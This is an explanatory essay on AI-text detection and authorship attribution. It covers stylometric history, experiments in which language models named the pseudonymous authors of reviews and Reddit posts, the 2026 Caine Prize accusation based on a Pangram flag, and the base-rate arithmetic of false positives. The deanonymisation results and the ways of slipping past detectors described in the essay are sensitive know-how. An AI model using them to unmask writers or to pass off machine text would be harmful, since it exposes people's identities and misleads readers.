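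Sun and colleagues' results also bear on the forecast that models will become undetectable as they get better at imitating human text. Their classifier distinguished a Google base model from one made by the French company Mistral with 98.4% accuracy, although developers train such models on much of the same web text. That accuracy implies a total variation distance of about 0.97 between the two models. This distance can't exceed the sum of their distances from human text, so at least one model must have been 0.48 or more away from human text. Faults such as endless repetition may account for part of that distance, and both models date from 2024, but they had clearly not converged on the same distribution of text.

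### Function words and a novelist's pseudonym

Scholars identified authors by counting words long before language models existed. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the *Federalist* papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788, and historians later disagreed about whether Hamilton or Madison had written 12 of them. Average sentence length didn't distinguish the two, at 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. But Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, found that Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

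A 2,000-word paper by Hamilton should therefore contain about six uses of "upon", and one by Madison usually none. If the word occurs independently at these rates, a paper of that length is nearly 300 times as likely to lack it if Madison wrote the paper as if Hamilton did. "Upon" is neither dull nor original, and a reader would probably not notice how often it appears. Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from many such words and attributed all 12 papers to Madison. Nobody can confirm the answer, and *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues that many of them were collaborations.

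In 2013 the *Sunday Times* received a tip that J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper consulted Patrick Juola, who develops software for comparing writing styles. Juola's *Rowling and "Galbraith"* describes how he used the software to run four tests, comparing 11 sections of the book with a novel by Rowling and novels by three established crime writers. Nine sections were closest to Rowling when compared by pairs of adjacent words, but eight were closest to Val McDermid when compared by groups of four characters. Only Rowling came first or second on every test. The newspaper asked Rowling's agent, and within a day Rowling confirmed that she had written the book.

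As was well known, the method could only pick the nearest of four candidates, even if a fifth person had written the book. Juola called the result "suggestive" and said it proved nothing by itself.

### Naming a reviewer from one review

Desai and colleagues gave a language model one human text and asked who wrote it, with no list of candidates, no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. By contrast, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified people behind pseudonymous accounts by searching the web or matching profiles across collections.

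The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. The reviews and their authors' names were never public, so no model could have memorised who wrote them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Opus 5.5 for 49% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%. Only one member of the research team, a former co-chair of the conference programme, had access to the reviews, so outsiders can't easily repeat this test.

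They can repeat the tests on public writing, for which the team collected texts published after September 22, 2026. Fable named the account behind 31% of Reddit comments. Its accuracy depended heavily on how prominent the author was:

| Author | Texts Fable attributed correctly |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
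| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction writer without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction writer with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction writer with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The likely reason is that a model's training data contains more text by prominent authors. Companies don't publish that data, so the researchers gave each model only an author's name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the author was. These ratings predicted success better than an account's recent activity did. Opus identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but less than 2% of texts by authors it rated as completely unknown.

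Dullness is an even less plausible explanation here than it was for companies. If all 3,342 reviewers had written the same number of reviews, a dullness score alone could identify 55% of them correctly only if it had at least 1,850 distinguishable levels, each belonging to a different reviewer.

But much of the evidence came from what the authors wrote about. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology and asked Opus to name two researchers who worked on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, Opus named one of them 76% of the time. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, likewise found that models could often pick a paper's author from five experts using only the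 title and abstract. They concluded that researchers reveal who they are through the problems they choose and how they frame them.

Wording also helps models identify authors. When Gemini 4 Argon reworded a set of private peer reviews, with instructions to keep the content but hide the author's style, the share that Opus and Argon could attribute to their authors fell from about 41% to 15%. Stories by famous authors were harder to disguise. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to Opus, it attributed 32 correctly before the rewording and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

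Text that Pangram labels as AI also seems to contain little that identifies a particular person. Pangram flagged about half of 1,559 recent public peer reviews. The models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews, while Opus did so for 28% of the rest. This is what one would expect if the labels were mostly right, but it doesn't prove they were, because reviewers who use AI may also be less prominent and so harder to identify.

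Even a confident identification can be mistaken if someone has imitated the author. For each of several hundred Reddit accounts, Opus wrote two comments in the user's style, knowing only the username and the forum. It then tried to identify who wrote each imitation. For 45% of the accounts that it knew and had recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the real user.

### An essay by an unknown student

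If a teacher suspects a student of using AI, a language model's failure to identify the student as the author is not evidence that AI wrote the essay. The student has probably published very little, so the model will have almost nothing to recognise. The topic doesn't distinguish the student either, because the whole class is writing about it.

Desai and colleagues also gave the models part of the answer in the naming experiments. They told the models that AI had written the text when they asked which model wrote it, and that a person had written it when they asked for a name. A language model asked which AI model wrote a student's own essay might well name one, just as Juola's software would have found a nearest match for any novel. The teacher first needs to know whether a machine wrote the essay. In a separate test of that question, the best general-purpose models did about as well as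 Pangram.

A teacher could also compare the essay with work that the student wrote under supervision. This is closer to traditional authorship attribution, which Mikros explains can work because people differ in how they combine many ordinary choices, even when no single choice is unusual. In the Unabomber case, 12 expressions, including "at any rate" and "presumably", together linked the bomber's manifesto to Ted Kaczynski's other writings. But the manifesto was long, and Juola had whole novels to compare. Juola said that tweets contain too little data for the method. A school essay is much closer in length to a tweet than to a novel, so the teacher would probably need several essays by the student, and even then might not get a clear answer.

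## The 2026 Caine Prize dispute, and what a verdict on one text can show

In October 2026 a journalist in *The Atlantic* suggested that AI had written the winning story of the Caine Prize, a major African literary prize, largely because the detector Pangram had flagged it. The author denied it, and a month later the prize's own review found no evidence that AI had produced the story. Low error rates in large tests can't settle a case like this, because the reliability of a single flag also depends on how common AI writing is among similar texts, whether the detector makes more mistakes with some writers than with others, and how the accuser chose the text. Drafts and other records of the writing process provide evidence that the finished text does not contain.

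### The accusation and the review

The Caine Prize for African Writing is a £10,000 award for a short story by an African author. The 2026 prize went to Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe on October 6, according to CNN's *An impossible argument to win* (2026). His story, "The Blue Fighter", is about a father whose obsession with exotic fish ruins his family financially. The magazine *The Shallow Tales Review* published it in 2025.

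On October 11 *The Atlantic* published Vauhini Vara's article "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had marked all of the winning story as AI-generated except an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara had also run earlier winning stories and a 2021 story by Kundizeza through the detector, which labelled them all as human.

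Vara relied on the story's style as well as on Pangram. In an interview described in the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), she pointed to its many metaphors and its repeated use of one sentence pattern, as in "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation". She conceded that no detector is 100% accurate.

Kundizeza denied the allegation on October 13. In his statement, which allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) quotes at length, he wrote that the story had "a concrete, documented history". He said that a poem by Vangile Gantsho about her father, which he had read at a writers' residency in Ghana, prompted him to write about his own family's hardships after his father gave up accountancy. He also rejected the comparison with his 2021 story, arguing that a writer can change style or improve a great deal in five years.

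Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told Vara, "I want proof that does not come from a machine." She planned to start by presuming Kundizeza was honest, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026). Wakatama had learned of the allegation two days before the article appeared, and told the BBC that the magazine should have investigated for longer. She objected to treating AI's verdict on an entry as final, but not to using AI to check entries. She also called Pangram "not yet tested", although several independent teams had tested it by then.

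The Caine Prize opened its review on the day the article appeared. The reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, such as when each file was created and saved. The review found four Word documents that preceded the final submission and represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. Kundizeza had begun developing the idea in April 2025 and finished the story in June, after much correspondence with the poet.

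On November 11 the trustees announced that they had found no evidence that generative AI produced the story, and that the award stood. They added that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for deciding who wrote a text. From 2027 the prize will require declarations about AI from publishers that submit stories and from shortlisted writers.

*The Atlantic* did not withdraw its article. In a reply quoted in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the magazine said that one of the most accurate detectors had rated the story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. The magazine said it was therefore "in the public interest" to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. Kundizeza told NPR that the decision was a relief but that some people still preferred to believe the Pangram score.

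### Bad writing as evidence of AI

Vara's article also called the story bad, "maudlin and full of tired tropes". The Week's *Pangram* (2026) quotes her remark that it "has all the personality of a chatbot", which she thought was probably no coincidence. She was treating the story's quality as a reason to doubt who wrote it. She linked quality and authorship again when she compared it with Kundizeza's 2021 story, which she found "really good" and so different in tone that it was as if someone else had written it.

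A maudlin story is somewhat more likely to be AI-written if AI stories are maudlin more often than human ones. But people have written a great many maudlin stories without AI. If sentimentality were twice as common in AI fiction as in human fiction, finding it would only double the odds that AI wrote a story. A flag from a good detector can multiply those odds by a hundred or more.

A reader can't simply add Vara's observations to Pangram's verdict, because the detector may respond to the same metaphors and sentence patterns she noticed. Her observations are separate evidence only to the extent that she noticed something the detector did not use. The sentence pattern also needs to be compared with human stories of the same kind, which a list of examples from one story can't do.

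Literary judgement is an unreliable guide to authorship because good readers disagree. The Caine judges gave first prize to a story that Vara thought was bad. Mutsaka quotes a linguist who studies English literature as saying the story "sounds human", but inferring human authorship from how a story reads is no safer than inferring machine authorship that way.

### The Commonwealth prize

A similar dispute had begun in May over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The literary magazine *Granta* had published the winner for the Caribbean region, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir. After readers accused Nazir of using AI, *The Atlantic* reported the results of running every winning story since 2012 through Pangram. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) says that Pangram found at least some AI use in Nazir's story and in two other writers' stories. Nazir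 went on to win the overall prize. NPR reports that the Commonwealth Foundation's own review found the allegations unfounded, but *Granta* will no longer publish the winners.

*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, viewed detectors differently from Wakatama. *The serpent in the code* (Global Voices, 2026) quotes her as seeing "a certain irony" in AI being the most efficient tool, apart from human hunches, for revealing AI writing.

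Readers also disagreed about whether the story was good. The judges had admired its "precise yet richly evocative" language, according to Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) found "wooden rhetoric" and poor similes in the same story, and argued that its real fault was that it read like AI, whoever had written it. That is a judgment of the story's quality, separate from the question of whether Nazir wrote it by hand. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* says critics often failed to distinguish genuine signs of AI writing from phrases and ideas that were merely unfamiliar to them.

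### Who gets accused

Many African writers and publishers objected that accusations like these fall mainly on Black and non-Western authors. The Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo called the practice "literary stop-and-frisk", and Wakatama told NPR that it was racism. The Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien had already lost a place on the longlist for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, over allegations of AI use that he denies. Philippe Jaenada won the prize in November and admitted the next day that he had used AI. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) links to a report on the admission with "double standards" in its headline, though the two cases may have involved very different uses of AI. The Peruvian novelist David Silva Rojas was also accused that autumn. According to *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano,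 2026), *El País* reported that Pangram had rated his prize-winning novel 99% AI-generated.

The complaint combines two possible problems. The detector may make more mistakes with some writers, and people may check some writers more often. Unequal checking can produce unequal accusations even if the detector's error rate is the same for everyone. Suppose two groups each publish 1,000 human-written stories, and the detector wrongly flags one story in 1,000 from either group. If journalists check 900 stories from the first group and 100 from the second, they should expect nine times as many false accusations in the first group. Testing the detector would never reveal this bias. And because the Caine Prize is only for African authors, checking its winners can only lead to accusations against African authors.

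Vara cited a paper by researchers at the Free University of Brussels, who found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged English writing by non-native speakers. The researchers still recommend using such tools only as a first step towards further investigation. Tests on English learners don't establish how a detector treats African fiction, since many African authors have used English since childhood.

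A more direct test used articles from the *Pan African Review*, which had published a piece arguing that detectors are biased against African writers. Whitcomb (2026) reports in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* that the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux ran 150 of its articles from before 2024 through Pangram, which flagged none of them. That rules out a false positive rate anywhere near the 61% that Liang and colleagues found for older detectors in 2023. It can't rule out a rate of 1%, because a detector with that rate would still pass all 150 articles about 22% of the time. The 25 earlier Caine winners are weaker evidence, because even if Pangram wrongly flagged 11% of such stories, it would have a 5% chance of clearing all 25. Even a 1% false positive rate greatly affects how strongly a flag suggests machine writing.

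### How often a flag is right

Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 stories, and a detector catches 97 of those 100. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human stories. Of the 196 flagged stories, 97 are AI-written, so a flag is right about half the time. If the false positive rate is 0.01%, the detector flags about one human story, and a flag is right about 99% of the time.

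The table varies the share of stories that AI wrote as well as the false positive rate. Each figure is the share of flags that are right, for a detector that always catches 97% of AI stories:

| False positive rate | AI wrote 0.1% of stories | AI wrote 1% | AI wrote 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

People often mistake the false positive rate for the chance that a flagged text is human. Very Fine Print, for example, takes a rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a text flagged by Pangram has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. That would be roughly correct if AI had written half of the texts tested. If AI had written 1% of them, the chance would be about 1 in 100, and if it had written 0.1%, about 1 in 11.

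A low average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for a minority of writers. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 stories come from writers whose style resembles a chatbot's, and that AI wrote 1% of the stories both in this group and among the rest. If the detector's false positive rate is 1% for this group and 0.01% for everyone else, the average is about 0.11%. A flag is then right only 49% of the time for writers in the group, compared with 99% for other writers, but an editor who knew only the average would trust flags on either group equally.

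Researchers have not measured how much prize-winning African fiction AI writes, or the detector's false positive rate for such fiction. Nobody knows which cell of the table applies, so a probability for "The Blue Fighter" would be guesswork. The company's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 24,000 comes from web pages. Emily Bender responded to the accusation by questioning how far such figures apply to a particular text.

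Running the same detector on the story again does not help. A detector that wrongly flags a story is responding to something in its words, and since those have not changed, it will give the same or nearly the same answer. If the two runs were independent, a second flag would cut a 1% false positive rate to 0.01% and turn even odds that a machine wrote the story into near certainty. A different detector can add evidence, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's. Two detectors trained on similar texts may both misclassify the work of the same unusual writer.

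Other stories by the same author can be more informative. Pangram labeled Kundizeza's 2021 story "human", which makes it less likely that the detector flags everything he writes. But his style may have changed since then, as he says any writer's may, and that change could have caused a false positive.

Checking many texts also creates more chances for error. If the detector's false positive rate were 1% for such stories, it would wrongly flag at least one of 26 human-written winners about 23% of the time. At 0.01%, the chance would be about 0.3%. But journalists, editors and readers now check stories from many prizes, and the public hears mainly about those a detector flags. Even at the lower rate, ten thousand human-written stories should produce about one false flag, and the story's author would face an accusation backed by the detector's 0.01% false positive rate.

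### An essay with three verdicts

The essayist Freddie deBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that Pangram gave contradictory verdicts on the same piece of writing. Someone had accused him of using AI in a year-old essay, citing Pangram's verdict on a section about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. deBoer reproduced the result in July, when Pangram labelled the section, of about 300 words, 100% AI with high confidence. It labelled the full essay of about 5,000 words, which includes that section, 100% human with high confidence. It also labelled smaller pieces of the section 100% human. He says that no language model wrote or edited any of it.

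As deBoer explains, Pangram's "100% AI" is the share of a text it attributes to AI, and a separate label gives its confidence, so a 100% verdict can still be uncertain. But the percentages for the essay and the section can't both be correct, because an entirely human text can't contain 300 words written by AI.

The pieces may have passed because they were short, since shorter texts provide less evidence. Suppose the detector requires odds of 1,000 to 1 to flag a text, and each of three 100-word pieces independently favours AI by 12 to 1. No piece reaches the threshold alone, but together they favour AI by 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728 to 1, so the detector flags the section. Pangram also biases its detector towards the "human" label to reduce false accusations, which makes it more likely to clear a short piece.

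How the detector splits long texts may explain the verdict on the full essay. According to the documentation for Pangram 3.1, released in January 2026, the detector can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, or about 750 English words. It divides longer texts into overlapping windows and scores each one. It then analyses more closely any places where its prediction is uncertain or neighbouring windows get different labels. Finally, it merges windows with similar scores and removes outliers.

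The section about Coates fits into a single window when submitted alone. Inside the essay, it would probably share its windows with several hundred words of other prose, which could pull the scores towards "human". If a window still stood out, the final step might discard it as an outlier. deBoer used the detector six months after version 3.1 was released, so the detector's exact procedure may have changed by then.

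Using the surrounding text is fairly reasonable. If one person wrote the whole essay, then 4,700 clearly human words are good evidence about the other 300. But the same method will hide a section that came from a chatbot. deBoer found that he could get Pangram to label AI text as human by placing it inside human text, and to label human text as AI by placing it inside AI text. He also added 71 words by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph he had written in 2017. The correct figure for that mixture is 23% AI, but according to its documentation, Pangram can only distinguish passages of about 75 words or more, so a reader shouldn't expect it to find the boundary.

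If deBoer's account is accurate, Pangram's flag on the section was an ordinary false positive. Neither length nor splitting explains it, since the section was four times the 75-word minimum in the documentation. The technical details also don't justify labeling two contradictory verdicts as high confidence. A detector should report lower confidence when its result depends so heavily on where the text is cut.

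The test doesn't show how often this happens, because deBoer was looking for contradictions and reported the ones he found. The accuser may also have been selective. A 5,000-word essay contains about 16 separate 300-word sections, so 500 such essays contain about 8,000. Even with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector has a 55% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of those sections. An accuser who can search a prolific writer's work and choose where each excerpt begins and ends has a good chance of finding one that the detector flags. This problem matters less for "The Blue Fighter", because Pangram marked almost the whole story as AI, not one selected excerpt.

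### What drafts and interviews add

Schnell describes several steps between a flag and a finding of misconduct. A text's resemblance to machine writing is some evidence that a machine wrote it. An accuser must then connect that conclusion to what a particular person did and show that it broke a rule. Each step needs further evidence. The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival, for instance, bans language models from generating, editing, revising or summarising any part of an entry. A writer who asked a chatbot to summarise background reading might break that rule without leaving a trace in the story.

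Provenance evidence is evidence of how a text was written. Drafts can show how an argument or plot developed, including passages the author later abandoned. Dated emails can show that an idea existed before the text did, as Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet may have done. An interviewer can ask why a character behaves a certain way and base the next question on the answer. Schnell points out that a detector can't do this, because it gets nothing new from the finished text. Two identically worded stories could have completely different histories, and only evidence from outside the text could distinguish them.

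An author's drafts can also change the probability that AI wrote a flagged story. Suppose AI writes 1% of stories, and a flagged story's author produces drafts of a kind that genuine authors are 20 times as likely to have as people who used AI. If the detector's false positive rate is 1%, the drafts reduce the probability that AI wrote the story from 49% to about 5%. If the rate is 0.01%, they reduce it from 99% to about 83%, and a fair investigator would want more evidence. These figures don't apply to Kundizeza's case, where nobody has measured the detector's error rate or how often people who use AI could produce comparable drafts.

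Provenance evidence also has weaknesses. Someone can retype a chatbot's story by hand, or ask a chatbot for rough drafts as well as a final one. Four files and 27 hours of work are more convincing if the text changes from one file to the next in ways that fit the author's explanation. The Caine Prize's statement summarises the findings without reproducing the drafts, so outsiders can't judge those changes. Missing drafts prove little, because many honest writers save over a single file.

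Writers can make stronger records if they begin before anyone accuses them. Schnell lists notes made at the time, authenticated workspaces, supervised writing and cryptographically signed records, though a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the record is complete. A record can also describe a mixed history that the labels "human" and "AI" don't capture. Readers know only from Schnell's account that GPT-5.6 Pro suggested early structures and drafted portions of Schnell's own article on detection, and that Schnell then rewrote most sections, corrected mathematical errors and asked another model to help with the language.
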